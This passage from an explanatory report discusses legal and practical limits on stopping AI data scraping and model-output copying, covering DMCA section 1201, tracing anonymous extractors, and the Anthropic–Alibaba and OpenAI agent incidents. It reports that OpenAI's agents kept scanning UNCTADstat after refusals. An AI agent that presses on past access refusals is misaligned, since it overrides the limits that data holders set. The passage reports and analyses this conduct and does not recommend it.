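Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated this section by ignoring robots.txt. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A password clearly does control access. The law is less settled on rate limits and CAPTCHAs, because the same reader can still get in by slowing down or solving the test. The section also covers only copyrighted works, so it offers little to a data holder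 whose records are bare facts.

In the UNCTADstat scans, the agents continued after refusals, which resembles circumvention, but the statistics were open to anyone. UN bodies also have a special legal status, and the case involves several countries, so it would be a poor test of US law even if UNCTAD wanted to sue.

### Extractors nobody can sue

Legal claims work best against a company that can be identified and located and has something to lose. A developer preparing to sell shares or win large customers may avoid data of doubtful origin even if the chance of a lawsuit is small. An anonymous extractor's chance of being penalised is close to zero, so its main costs are identities, traffic and labour.

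Verifying clients' identities makes accounts more expensive to obtain and easier to trace. Marker records and detailed logs also help with tracing, because they can connect a copy with the account that made it. Relaying requests through intermediate servers makes tracing harder. A court can order a server's operator to say who used it, but the operator may have kept no records or may be in a country where the order has no force.

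Even if the data holder knows who copied the data, it may be unable to enforce a judgment abroad. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns to particular laboratories, and in some cases to individual researchers or senior staff. In the Alibaba case, it complained in a letter to the US Senate. Kundu reports that two days after the letter, the US Commerce Department imposed strict restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, out of concern that China and others could use the models against US interests. Anthropic then temporarily disabled public access to both. Customers around the world lost access because of copying they had no part in, and Anthropic still could not retrieve the model replies that Alibaba had allegedly collected.

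The incidents with OpenAI's agents are different because the company is known, is based in the United States, and has notified the affected organisations. It is less clear what those organisations could claim. UNCTAD and the Department of Education reported no disruption, and the agents obtained no confidential information from either, so there may be little damage to compensate. An organisation that suffered an outage would have a stronger case if it had kept logs showing which requests caused the outage. Most small websites delete such logs within weeks or months, and OpenAI sent its notifications about three months after the June traffic.
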